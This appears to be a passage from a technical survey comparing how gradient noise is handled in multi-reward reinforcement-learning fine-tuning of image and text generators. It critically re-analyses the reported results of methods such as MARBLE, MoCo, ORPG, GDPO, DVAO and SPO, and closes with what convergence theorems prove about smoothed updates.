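MARBLE provides the most direct evidence because it trained the same image model with five decays. Scores rose as the decay went from 0.1 to 0.7 and fell again at 0.9. We would expect this pattern if stronger smoothing removes noise at first but eventually makes the coefficients too old. The evidence from other methods is weaker, and in one case the published settings suggest the runs used almost no smoothing.

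### The MARBLE runs

Zhao and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using the DiffusionNFT loss and five rewards, on 16 H200 GPUs. They scored the finished models on those five rewards and on three reward models not used in training: Aesthetic Score, ImageReward and UniReward.

The experiments compared MARBLE with two other ways of training on all five rewards. The simpler one trains on the sum of the five scores. The other is a hand-made five-stage schedule from Zheng and colleagues. It runs 800 iterations on the three general-purpose rewards, 300 with GenEval added, 200 on the general-purpose rewards again, another 200 with GenEval, and a final 100 with OCR in place of GenEval.

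| | Original model with guidance | Scores added first | Five-stage schedule | MARBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| OCR | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.53 | 23.80 | 22.83 |
| CLIPScore | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.293 | 0.286 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.300 | 0.331 | 0.355 |
| Aesthetic | 5.36 | 6.15 | 6.01 | 6.59 |
| ImageReward | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.53 |
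| UniReward | 3.03 | 3.04 | 3.49 | 3.52 |

The original model scores much higher in this table than in the first section's because here it uses classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. The fine-tuned DiffusionNFT and MARBLE models don't use guidance. The model trained on summed scores has a worse PickScore and CLIPScore than the original model with guidance.

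MARBLE clearly beats summing the scores, but its lead over the five-stage schedule depends on which scores we count. Zhao and colleagues standardise each score and average all eight, which puts MARBLE ahead by 1.12 to 1.02. If we repeat their calculation with only the five training rewards, the schedule leads by 1.08 to 0.93. If we instead drop only the Aesthetic Score and average the other seven, the schedule leads by 1.05 to 0.97. MARBLE is still more practical because it needs only one run and no hand-made schedule.

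The five-stage schedule also adds scores within each stage, yet it reached the highest PickScore of the four. Adding scores therefore cannot be the only reason the summed run did badly.

Twenty participants rated 30 anonymised images per method on a five-point scale. MARBLE averaged 4.41 for image quality, compared with 3.58 for the five-stage schedule and 2.79 for the summed scores. Zhao and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for these ratings.

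### Five decays

Zhao and colleagues tested smoothing itself by varying the decay of the running average over the balancing coefficients. The second and third columns below come from the previous section's formulas, which assume independent errors. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Decay | Variance of coefficients divided by | Age of coefficients in steps | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 |
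|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 21.52 | 0.261 | 0.292 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 21.76 | 0.266 | 0.312 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 15 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 22.02 | 0.276 | 0.340 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 95 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 22.14 | 0.272 | 0.342 |
| Fixed coefficients of 0.2 | | | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.272 | 0.346 |
| Scores added first | | | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 |

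The sweep has no run without smoothing, but a decay of 0.1 comes close because it lowers the variance of the coefficients by only 18%. At that decay, MARBLE did worse than the summed scores on all five training rewards and no better than fixed coefficients on any of them. Choosing coefficients from the gradients therefore helped only when MARBLE also averaged the coefficients.

OCR was 0.80 with a decay of 0.1 and 0.96 with a decay of 0.7. The size of this effect is surprising, because averaging does not change the total weight of each solver error over a run. Perhaps the model quickly loses its ability to render text when a refresh gives OCR a low coefficient for nine steps, and regains it slowly.

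The training curves are consistent with the final scores. On their project page, Zhao and colleagues describe the curves at decays of 0.1 and 0.3 as noisy and unstable, and the curve at 0.9 as too slow to adapt.

### How much of this could be chance?

Zhao and colleagues report one set of scores for each setting and no spread across repeated runs. The full method's scores differ between their tables, which gives a rough idea of that spread. It scores 0.94 on GenEval, 22.83 on PickScore and 3.52 on UniReward in the main comparison and both sweeps, but 0.93, 22.62 and 3.45 in the table that removes one component at a time. Its results on OCR, HPSv2.1 and the Aesthetic Score are the same in both cases.

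If the two rows come from separate runs, chance can change PickScore by about 0.2. The PickScore gap between decays of 0.1 and 0.7 is 1.31, more than six times as large. GenEval and OCR differ by only 0.01 between decays of 0.5 and 0.7, which is too little to support choosing one decay over the other.

All eight scores rise with each increase in the decay from 0.1 to 0.7. If the decay had no effect and the scores moved together, four runs would fall in that order by chance one time in 24. This is fairly good evidence that some smoothing works better than very little smoothing, but the evidence that 0.9 is worse than 0.7 rests on a single run.

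The headline result uses the best of the five decays, chosen on the same scores that the main table reports, so it is probably a little too favourable. Zhao and colleagues also got their best final model by using adaptive coefficients for most of training and equal coefficients for a short stage at the end. They do not say which reported runs included that stage, but it could explain why the full method has two sets of scores.

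### How often to refresh the coefficients

A second sweep keeps the decay at 0.7 and varies $N$, the number of steps between refreshes.

| Refresh interval | Average backward passes per step, relative to one reward | Age of coefficients in steps | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 14 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 22.51 | 0.280 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 |
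| 20 | 1.25 | 57 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 21.97 | 0.277 | 0.332 |

Intervals of 5 and 10 gave similar results, while 20 was worse than 10 on every score. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to coefficients that lag behind the changing gradients.

Comparing runs across the two sweeps helps separate the effects of noise and delay. The coefficients were about 14 steps old in the run with an interval of 5 and a decay of 0.7, and about 15 steps old in the run with an interval of 10 and a decay of 0.5. Smoothing divided the variance by 5.7 in the first run and by 3.0 in the second. The first run, which had less noise, scored higher on PickScore (22.51 against 22.02), HPSv2.1 (0.350 against 0.340) and the Aesthetic Score (6.56 against 6.14), and the two runs were within 0.01 of each other on GenEval and OCR. This suggests that noise itself harms at least the general-purpose rewards, although the comparison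 is again between single runs.

### Solving at every step

Zhao and colleagues also tried solving for new coefficients at every step. This variant scored 0.92 on GenEval, 0.92 on OCR, 21.32 on PickScore, 0.267 on CLIPScore and 0.301 on HPSv2.1. They blame these scores on the coefficients fluctuating from batch to batch.

The comparison also changes how the gradients are scaled, though. The full method applies the coefficients to unscaled gradients in nine steps out of ten. When the program solves at every step, it combines gradients that it has scaled to the same length, so a weak, noisy reward gradient is as long as a strong one. The lower scores could come from this scaling, from the fluctuating coefficients, or from both.

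This variant's scores are also almost the same as those of the summed-score run (0.92, 0.91, 21.53, 0.267 and 0.300), which is odd because the two methods have little in common. If noise had only pushed the coefficients towards equality, the scores should have been close to those of the run with fixed coefficients, which reached 22.64 on PickScore.

The slowdown from solving at every step is easier to measure. Training ran at 0.56 times the speed of the summed-score version, so each step took about 1.8 times as long. The five extra backward passes therefore added about 0.8 of a normal step, or 16% each. With a refresh every ten steps, the expected slowdown is about 8%, and the measured one was 3%. Backward passes take up a modest part of the total time, which explains why the method adds little training time when the coefficients are reused.

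Simpler fixes did not match MARBLE. Doubling the weights of GenEval and OCR in the summed score gave 0.90 on GenEval and 0.92 on OCR, which was not a clear improvement for either, and lowered PickScore to 21.06.

### How often does the update oppose a reward?

Zhao and colleagues attribute MARBLE's advantage to the direction of its updates. They computed all five reward gradients on each of five mini-batches and measured the cosine between each gradient and two update directions. One is the plain average of the five gradients, which they call the weighted sum, and the other is MARBLE's freshly solved direction.

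| Average over five mini-batches | Plain average | Solved direction |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cosine with any reward gradient | −0.13 | +0.37 |
| Mean cosine with the five gradients | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Variance of the cosine across rewards | 0.161 | 0.006 |
| Share of batches in which the update opposes a reward | 80% | 0% |

The 80% figure, also in the paper's abstract, means four batches out of five. With so few batches, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 28% to over 99%. The minimum-norm rule guarantees the zero for the solved direction.

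The label "weighted sum" is also misleading. Averaging the five gradients is equivalent to training with fixed coefficients of 0.2, by the same result that lets MARBLE reuse its coefficients, and differs from the update that comes from adding the scores first. The run with fixed coefficients nearly matched MARBLE on PickScore and HPSv2.1, so frequent conflicts of this kind did not prevent good results on those rewards. The measurement therefore does not explain why the summed-score run did so much worse.

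MARBLE's updates may also conflict with some rewards on the nine in ten steps that reuse coefficients. These steps apply smoothed coefficients, which stay fairly close to 0.2, to unnormalized gradients, so the update direction is probably closer to the plain average than to the solved direction. Zhao and colleagues report no cosines for these steps.

The average of +0.37 over five batches implies that at least one batch contained a pair of reward gradients with a negative cosine. If no two of five unit-length gradients have a negative cosine, their shortest weighted average is at least $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$ long. The lowest cosine between the solved direction and the gradients equals the length of that weighted average, so it would also be at least 0.45. The rewards may truly conflict, or noise may have made the gradients look opposed.

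### Averaging the gradients: MoCo

MoCo averages each reward's gradient instead of the coefficients, which in theory corrects more of the solver's bias. Fernando and colleagues tested it on MT10, a benchmark of ten simulated robot-control tasks that one network must learn at the same time. They trained every method for two million steps with five random seeds and reported the highest average success rate reached during training.

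| Method | Success rate ± standard error |
|---|---|
| One network trained on all tasks, no gradient adjustment | 0.49 ± 0.073 |
| PCGrad | 0.72 ± 0.022 |
| MoCo | 0.75 ± 0.050 |
| CAGrad | 0.83 ± 0.045 |
| CAGrad with MoCo's averaged gradients | 0.86 ± 0.022 |
| A separate network for each task | 0.90 ± 0.032 |

MoCo alone did worse than CAGrad. Adding MoCo's correction to CAGrad raised the success rate by 0.03, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.05, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Reporting the best of 200 evaluations also favours methods whose success rate fluctuates, because a fluctuating curve has higher peaks.

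A more serious doubt is whether the robot experiments did much averaging at all. Fernando and colleagues list a tracking step of 0.99 for these runs. In MoCo's update rule, this corresponds to a decay of 0.01, which lowers the variance of the gradient estimates by only 2%. Unless the listed number is really the decay, any gain must have come from something other than averaging.

Some of MoCo's image experiments did use long averages. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the network had to label each pixel and estimate its distance. The tracking step started at 0.05 and shrank with the square root of the step number, so after 10,000 steps the decay was 0.9995 and the average lagged by about 2,000 steps. On average, MoCo scored 9.9% worse than separate networks for each task, compared with 11.6% worse for CAGrad and 18.3% worse for PCGrad.

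In the comparison closest to a test of smoothing, MoCo and the ordinary minimum-norm rule ran on the same network with two object-recognition datasets, Office-31 and Office-Home. MoCo's accuracy was 1.45% better than that of equal weights on Office-31 and 0.27% better on Office-Home, while the ordinary minimum-norm rule's was 0.94% and 1.11% worse. MoCo also changes its coefficients gradually, so these gains may not come only from averaging the gradients.

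These image results are averages over three runs, without error bars, but other experiments in the same paper give an idea of the noise. Fernando and colleagues added MoCo's correction to PCGrad and CAGrad on Cityscapes with a tracking step of 0.99, which means almost no averaging. PCGrad's shortfall grew from 18.3% to 20.1%, and CAGrad's shrank from 11.6% to 10.1%. On NYU-v2, a set of indoor scenes, CAGrad's average result improved by 1.2 points with a shrinking tracking step. The changes on Cityscapes were about as large, even with almost no averaging.

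### Coordinating gradients without averaging over time: ORPG

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a recent method for language models, uses no running average beyond the momentum in the AdamW optimiser. It computes a separate gradient for each of two rewards and chooses new coefficients for combining them at every mini-batch. When the two gradients agree, it adds them but shifts some influence from the longer to the shorter. When they conflict, it removes the opposing components, as PCGrad does, or protects the more important reward if there is one.

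They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, for 100 steps with three random seeds per method. In one task, the two rewards measured how useful and how harmless the answers were. The baselines were GRPO on combined rewards; GDPO, which normalises the advantages for each reward before adding them; and GD²PO, which also filters out advantages that conflict.

| Method | Useful | Harmless |
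|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 ± 0.028 | 6.411 ± 0.038 |
| GDPO | 5.174 ± 0.005 | 6.435 ± 0.047 |
| GD²PO | 5.168 ± 0.005 | 6.458 ± 0.013 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.193 ± 0.073 | 6.695 ± 0.085 |
| Separate gradients, CAGrad | 5.183 ± 0.002 | 6.626 ± 0.002 |
| ORPG | 5.589 ± 0.0004 | 6.904 ± 0.001 |

ORPG beat every baseline on both scores without smoothing, perhaps because the reward gradients mostly agreed. The cosine between them averaged 0.66 in the first third of training and 0.27 in the last third. When Fang and colleagues simply added the gradients, they recorded no conflicts. Some of this agreement may come from the gradients sharing rollouts, because errors in those rollouts can make two gradients look alike.

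The ORPG rule also changes the update very little, so noise in its coefficients can do little harm. At a cosine of 0.66, the rebalanced direction gets a weight of only 0.165, and the plain sum gets the rest. If one gradient is four times as long as the other, this turns the update by about one degree. Surprisingly, such a small turn raised the usefulness score by 0.4. Small turns in the same direction at every step can add up over training in a way that random errors do not, but Fang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

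The reported spread across runs also looks too small. On 512 evaluation prompts from the Alpaca dataset, with one randomly sampled answer per prompt, ORPG's scores have a standard deviation of 0.002 across three runs. Sampling alone would produce a larger spread unless the score for a typical prompt varied by less than about 0.05 from one answer to the next. The true uncertainty is probably larger than reported, but the gap to the baselines would remain clear even if the error were much larger.

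The second task rewarded short responses and correct answers to mathematics problems. ORPG reached an average accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 65.5% for the original model and 59.4% to 60.7% for the three baselines. Adding the separate gradients gave 66.0%, so most of the lead over the baselines comes from choices that all versions of the method share, such as rewarding short answers only when they are correct. On a combined measure of accuracy and length, simple addition did slightly better than ORPG (0.524 against 0.523).

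These runs show that a method with two rewards that mostly agree can beat common baselines without a running average. Fang and colleagues did not try adding a running average, so their results don't show whether it would have helped. MARBLE's setting is harder because it has five rewards, two of which give no signal on many images.

### Slowing the old policy in DiffusionNFT

Parameter averaging also seems to matter for stability. By default, Zheng and colleagues raise the decay of the old policy's running average by 0.001 per iteration, up to 0.5.

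Training on OCR alone was unstable with this schedule, although the score came close to its maximum of 1 within 100 iterations. They therefore raised the limit to 0.999, at which the old policy moves only a thousandth of the way towards the trained network in each iteration. They used a limit of 0.95 for the OCR stage of their five-stage schedule.

They give no scores or curves for OCR with and without the change, so the report is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The description is also incomplete. With the default increase of 0.001 per iteration, the decay reaches 0.5 only at iteration 500, but their OCR run lasted 150 iterations. A higher limit alone would have changed nothing, so the decay must also have risen faster.

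Noise is a plausible cause of the instability. Once most pictures have correct lettering, few rollouts in a batch carry useful information about the reward, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls. However, updating the old policy slowly also keeps the network from drifting far from the model that generated its training pictures, so the fix would work even if the instability came from overly large steps rather than noise.

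## Can the noise be reduced before any smoothing?

A moving average reduces gradient noise by including gradients from old batches, but it adds a delay. A training program can avoid the delay by improving the gradient estimate within each step. It can generate more rollouts, compute better advantages from the rollouts it has, or use an estimator with less variance.

### Larger batches

A batch with $n$ times as many prompts gives a gradient with $1/n$ of the variance. It therefore has the same noise as an EMA with decay $\rho$ when

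$$n = \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

An EMA with a decay of 0.9 reduces noise as much as averaging 19 independent batches, and one with a decay of 0.7 reduces it as much as averaging 5.7. Unlike the EMA, a large batch has no lag, because every rollout comes from the current model.

Computation grows in proportion to the batch size. Choi, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, using 48 prompts and 24 images per prompt for each update. Their 500 updates took about 41 hours on six H100 processors. With a batch 19 times larger, each update would need almost 22,000 images and the run would take about a month, whereas the EMA requires no extra images.

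The earlier formula for GRPO's error shows that extra rollouts help most when used on new prompts. Larger groups still help when few images satisfy the reward. At a success rate of 5%, a group of 24 images contains no successes 29% of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for a group of 8.

If the total number of images is fixed, a batch 19 times larger would cut the number of updates from 500 to 26. The larger batch helps little with fixed weights, because the errors of many small steps cancel anyway. It helps more with the minimum-norm solver, whose systematic error does not cancel. In the earlier example of two opposed gradients, it corrects the weights exactly as much as averaging the gradients with a decay of 0.9 does.

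MARBLE solves for its coefficients on only one step in ten, so it could use more images on those steps alone. Using 5.7 times as many there would raise total generation by 47%. The coefficients would be about as steady as with a decay of 0.7, but on average only 5 steps old instead of 28.

Larger batches reduce sampling noise in every method, for both images and text, but they cannot correct errors that the reward model repeats in every batch.

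### Normalising each reward separately

Several recent methods keep the number of rollouts the same and change the advantage that multiplies each rollout's gradient. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by a flaw in GRPO that appears when it adds rewards together before computing advantages. With two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the total scores are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although in the latter case the second rollout satisfies both rewards instead of one.

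GDPO normalises each reward's advantage within the group and then adds the results. The totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. A second normalisation, across the whole batch, keeps the size of the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

GDPO does not recover every lost distinction. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe three rollouts that each score a total of 1, where two satisfy the first reward and one satisfies the second. They write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, which is true for each reward separately. But the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they sum to zero when the rewards are weighted equally.

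GDPO was tested only on text tasks (tool calling, mathematics and programming). Its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 2.3% higher for a 4-billion-parameter one. On tool calling, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation matched GDPO's gains in correctness but did not learn the required format.

In *Multi-GRPO*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already normalised each reward separately for images, including rewards for lettering and colour. They report steadier training and better alignment with several rewards.

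Normalising each reward separately stops random variation in a widely spread reward from obscuring a narrowly spread one. It does not change the randomness of the prompts and rollouts, and each baseline still comes from one small group. Like any division by the group's standard deviation, it can also amplify errors in the reward model when scores are nearly equal.

### Weighting by spread

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, take the opposite approach and give more weight to rewards with a larger standard deviation $\sigma_k$ within the group. With user-chosen weights $w_k$, the advantage is

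$$A^{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k A_k}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k} = \frac{r_{\text{sum}} - \text{mean}(r_{\text{sum}})}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}$$

The second form follows because $\sigma_k A_k$ is the reward minus its group mean. Its numerator is the same as that of GRPO on the summed score $r_{\text{sum}}$, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the sum. Within a group, DVAO therefore gives the rollouts the same ranking and relative spacing as adding the scores does.

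DVAO changes how much each prompt counts. Jiang and colleagues prove that its advantages are never larger than those from the summed score. For two equally spread rewards with correlation $q$, they are $\sqrt{(1+q)/2}$ times as large. The factor is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 0.32 for a correlation of −0.8, so prompts on which the rewards disagree have less influence.

DVAO thus keeps the sensitivity to scale that GDPO removes. In the first section's example, two rewards on different scales ranked four images in opposite order. DVAO gives these images advantages of −1.21, −0.40, 0.40 and 1.21, so the second reward has hardly any effect, whereas advantages computed separately for each reward cancel. Scale was less of a problem in the DVAO experiments because all the rewards lay between 0 and 1. Image scores such as PickScore and CLIPScore would need rescaling first.

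These experiments also used only text. On mathematics, the two rewards were accuracy and staying within a length limit. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B within limit | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 90.4 | 33.3 | 94.3 |
| GRPO on accuracy alone | 39.9 | 77.8 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
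| Scores added first | 39.0 | 96.4 | 46.3 | 98.7 |
| Separate advantages, fixed weights | 38.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 98.8 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 | 14.7 | 100.0 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 99.9 |

With the smaller model, DVAO clearly outperforms adding the scores, and with the larger one it leads by about one point. The table doesn't include the spread across runs.

The GDPO result is strange because GDPO differs from the method in the row above only in its batch-wide normalisation, yet its accuracy fell far below that of the untrained model. By contrast, Liu, Dong and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without that normalisation. In the ORPG experiments on mathematics, GDPO ended only five or six points below the original model. The choice of weights and reward definitions probably matters as much as the normalisation rule, so these comparisons do not establish a general ranking.

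### Dropping rollouts on which rewards disagree

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, start from GDPO's separate advantages and discard some rollouts before adding them up. Their strict rule drops a rollout if any two of its advantages have opposite signs. A softer rule keeps it if

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_k\right|}{\sum_k |w_k A_k|} > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. With equal weights, advantages of 1.34 and −0.45 give a ratio of 0.50. The GD²PO paper calls this a signal-to-noise ratio, but it measures how far the rewards cancel on one rollout, not how much a gradient estimate would vary between batches. The method then multiplies each prompt's update by the fraction of its rollouts that survive.

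The accompanying variance argument, presented as heuristic, also shows a drawback of dropping rollouts. If the remaining rollouts are independent, the expected update divided by its standard deviation grows with the square root of their number. Dropping half of the rollouts therefore helps only if the average remaining rollout has a ratio at least 1.41 times that of the average rollout before.

The strict rule discards more rollouts as the number of rewards grows. If five rewards have independent advantages that are equally likely to be positive or negative, all five signs agree for one rollout in 16, so a group of 24 images would keep 1.5 on average. The softer rule mostly removes rollouts whose combined advantage is small, and these contribute little to the gradient.

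The filter can remove rollouts where errors in the reward scores cause a disagreement. It also removes rollouts where the disagreement comes from a real trade-off, such as an answer that is more useful because it is less cautious, and this changes the expected gradient. Sampling noise remains, and fewer rollouts are left to average it out.

GD²PO beat GRPO and GDPO in its own paper's tests of language models on tool calling and on helpfulness and safety. But in the ORPG comparison on usefulness and harmlessness, it performed about the same as GDPO.

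### A baseline that carries over between steps

SPO, the single-answer method described earlier, goes further and gives up the group. After each result $r$, Xu and Ding update the stored success rate $\hat v$ that serves as the prompt's baseline:

$$\hat v \leftarrow \hat v + \frac{1}{\rho N + 1}\,(r - \hat v)$$

Here $N$ is the effective number of past results behind the estimate. When $N$ has settled at $1/(1-\rho)$, this is an ordinary EMA with decay $\rho$. The more the model has changed since the prompt was last used, the faster old results lose weight in the estimate.

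This is smoothing across steps, but it has a much smaller downside than averaging gradients. Xu and Ding compute each advantage from the value stored before the new result arrives, so the baseline does not depend on the current answer. An outdated baseline therefore adds variance but leaves the expected policy gradient correct, apart from the effect of the later normalisation across the batch.

The extra variance is modest. With a true success rate of 0.5, the reward variance is 0.25. A stored estimate that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01, or 4%. The mean of eight fresh answers adds 0.25/8, or 12.5%. The stored estimate therefore adds less variance than the mean as long as its error is below about 0.18.

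SPO also generates more answers for prompts with an estimated success rate near one half, where the outcome is least certain. On five hard mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SPO scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than one trained with GRPO. Each score used a majority vote over 32 answers per question.

The method removes most of the baseline noise and the noise from estimating a standard deviation in each small group. It also doesn't waste groups in which all answers score the same. The randomness of the single answer and errors in the reward remain.

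SPO has so far been used for text, and moving it to images would be difficult because training rarely repeats a prompt. A run of 500 updates with 48 prompts each draws 24,000 prompts. The lettering set that Chen and colleagues used for ReCAST has 19,652 prompts, so each would come up about 1.2 times on average, and the stored estimates would have almost no history.

### Velocity-based losses

Another option is to avoid the random next-state targets of trajectory-based methods. Choi, Guo and colleagues write each trajectory-based denoising step as a regression toward a noisy velocity and derive the variance of its target, per coordinate:

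$$\frac{4t^2\sigma_t^2}{\big(2t+\sigma_t^2(1-t)\big)^2\,\Delta t}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the sampler's noise setting and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. With $\sigma_t = 1$, the variance halfway along a path is 4.4 for ten steps and 8.9 for twenty. But the loss weights each step in proportion to $\Delta t$, so the noisier targets of a finer path each get less weight.

Their own method, reward-based velocity matching (RVM), uses the finished picture as its target instead. It multiplies the ordinary velocity loss by the advantage and can add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Targeting the finished picture removes the noise from the sampled step, but the fresh noise and the finished pictures still add randomness, as in DiffusionNFT. Choi, Guo and colleagues caution that comparing the variance of the complete gradients would require matching assumptions about sampling and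 weighting.

The RVM experiments covered images and video. On the video generator Wan2.1, RVM scored 84.1 on the VBench benchmark, compared with 79.5 for DanceGRPO and 75.9 for Flow-GRPO. The original model scored 76.0 without guidance and 83.1 with it. Much of RVM's lead over DanceGRPO may have other causes, because the DanceGRPO score comes from an earlier paper that used a different sampler, and RVM had an additional reward for motion.

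The image results also show that a less noisy target does not by itself ensure a better score. On lettering, velocity-based methods scored from 0.80 (Advantage Weighted Matching) to 0.95 (RVM), while the trajectory-based Flow-GRPO scored 0.92.

The difference in compute is easier to see. For 256 videos, one RVM iteration took 5.8 GPU-hours, compared with 13.5 for Flow-GRPO and 14.5 for DanceGRPO. RVM's sampler calls the network fewer times, and its update uses fewer noise levels. With DanceGRPO's GPU-hours, RVM could use a batch 2.5 times larger, which would reduce the noise as much as an EMA with a decay of 0.43.

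Velocity-based methods can also reduce noise without generating more videos. RVM draws one noise level for each generated video, but it could draw several. If half of the gradient's variance came from the choice of videos and half from the fresh noise, four draws per video would lower the total variance by 37.5%. Each extra draw requires another forward and backward pass.

### Credit for each denoising step

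ReCAST, a method from Chen and colleagues, reduces the gradient noise that arises when a reward is applied at denoising steps where it carries little information. It gives each reward its own weight at each step. The user sets each reward's total weight, every step receives the same total weight, and the method chooses how to spread each reward's weight over the steps.

To find the useful steps, they take images from a stronger generator, add noise up to a given level, and let the current model finish each one 16 times. The average scores show how much of the difference between good and bad images is already determined at that noise level. This information was concentrated at the noisy end of the path for rewards that score lettering and object composition, and spread almost evenly along the path for CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore.

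The tests of ReCAST used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the DiffusionNFT loss, five reward budgets and three random seeds. With lettering among the rewards, the weighted total rose from 2.867 with fixed weights to 2.920 with ReCAST, which won 11 of 15 matched comparisons. With GenEval in place of lettering, the two methods scored about the same, at 2.881 for fixed weights and 2.878 for ReCAST. In both settings, ReCAST scored higher on average on four reward models not used in training, but with GenEval it won only 9 or 10 of 15 comparisons on each, which could easily happen by chance.

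On a ten-step path, with 80 prompts, 8 images per prompt and 16 completions per noise level, the measurement needs about as much denoising as 20 training steps. With the same counts on the 25-step path used for training, it would need the equivalent of about 115 training steps, and the whole run lasted 180. One measurement serves several budgets and seeds. ReCAST leaves the randomness of the rollouts and any errors in the final scores unchanged.

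Lyu and colleagues reduce a related source of noise in trajectory-based image training. Their sampler branches at a few early denoising steps, so several finished images share the same early steps, and those steps receive the images' average score. With four independent branches, later steps add a quarter as much variance to that score. Branches also share their early network evaluations, which saves computation. The random target at each denoising step remains a source of noise.

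### Differentiating through the reward model

When the reward is a neural network, the program can also compute how the score changes with each part of the image and pass that derivative back to the generator's parameters. This reward gradient gives a direction in which to change the whole image, whereas a policy gradient uses only the image's score.

In a simple case, the generator draws a vector of $d$ numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is the first number. The reward rises at a rate of 1 as the mean moves along the first coordinate, and direct differentiation gives this gradient exactly from a single sample. The policy gradient with a perfect baseline is right on average, but its total variance is $d+1$, so with $d = 10{,}000$ the SNR of one sample is about 0.0001. Real reward models are not linear, so their derivatives vary between images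 and direct differentiation is noisy too. The policy gradient, however, still has to estimate the direction from the rewards of random samples alone.

*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the main families of fine-tuning methods on image and video generators that need only a few denoising steps. It adapted Flow-GRPO, Advantage Weighted Matching, DiffusionNFT and two reward-gradient methods, and ran them with the same code for sampling, rewards and evaluation. The reward-gradient methods were the most effective wherever the reward was differentiable and computing its gradient was feasible. ReFL, the simpler of the two, was a strong baseline.

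When the program could not use reward gradients, DiffusionNFT-style methods generally reached high rewards in relatively few iterations, although each iteration sometimes took longer. Variants with an auxiliary network that tracks the generator's output took less time per iteration on images but more on video. Several of these variants did worse on rewards they were not trained on.

The ranking fits the noise explanation, but Lin and colleagues compared rewards and training speed, not gradient variance. Direct differentiation removes the noise that comes from estimating a direction from random samples. Variation between prompts and images remains, and the update follows the reward model's systematic mistakes as accurately as its correct judgements. Direct differentiation also fails for the rewards with the noisiest gradients, because counts of wrong letters or detected objects have no useful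 derivative.

Few-step generators also make larger batches more practical. Lin and colleagues point out that generation usually takes most of the compute in training with a many-step sampler. Going from 25 steps to 4 allows a batch about six times larger for the same generation compute. The larger batch would reduce noise about as much as an EMA with a decay of 0.72, which is close to the best setting in the MARBLE experiments, without adding lag. The compute needed for the gradients would still grow sixfold.

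## What do the convergence theorems prove about smoothed updates?

The theorems prove that training approaches a Pareto-stationary point and show how fast, but they do not prove that this point is a good one. The fastest rates hold only for coefficients that change very slowly. The theorems are about minimising losses, but they apply directly to rewards because maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative.

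### What converges

A parameter setting is Pareto-stationary if some weighted average of the true reward gradients is zero:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k g_k = 0 \quad\text{for some}\quad \alpha_k \ge 0,\ \ \sum_k\alpha_k = 1$$

At such a point the minimum-norm direction $d$, the shortest weighted average, has length zero. Elsewhere its length measures how much room for joint improvement remains: among all steps of length one, the step that does best for the slowest-improving reward raises that reward at a rate of $\|d\|$. The theorems bound the average of $\|d\|^2$ over a run of $T$ steps:

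$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|d(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{C}{T^{a}}$$

Halving the right-hand side takes $2^{1/a}$ times as many steps. The constant $C$ depends on the noise, the curvature and the starting point. Because the bound is on an average, it applies to a step picked at random from the run, but not necessarily to the last step. Practitioners normally keep the model from the last step.

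A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Pareto-stationarity is a weaker property. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, describe it as necessary for optimality. It is sufficient only if the losses have a special shape. Yang and colleagues restate a classical result that if every loss is convex (bowl-shaped), no other setting can beat a Pareto-stationary point on all losses at once. If every loss also curves upward in all directions, the point is Pareto-optimal. These results do not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

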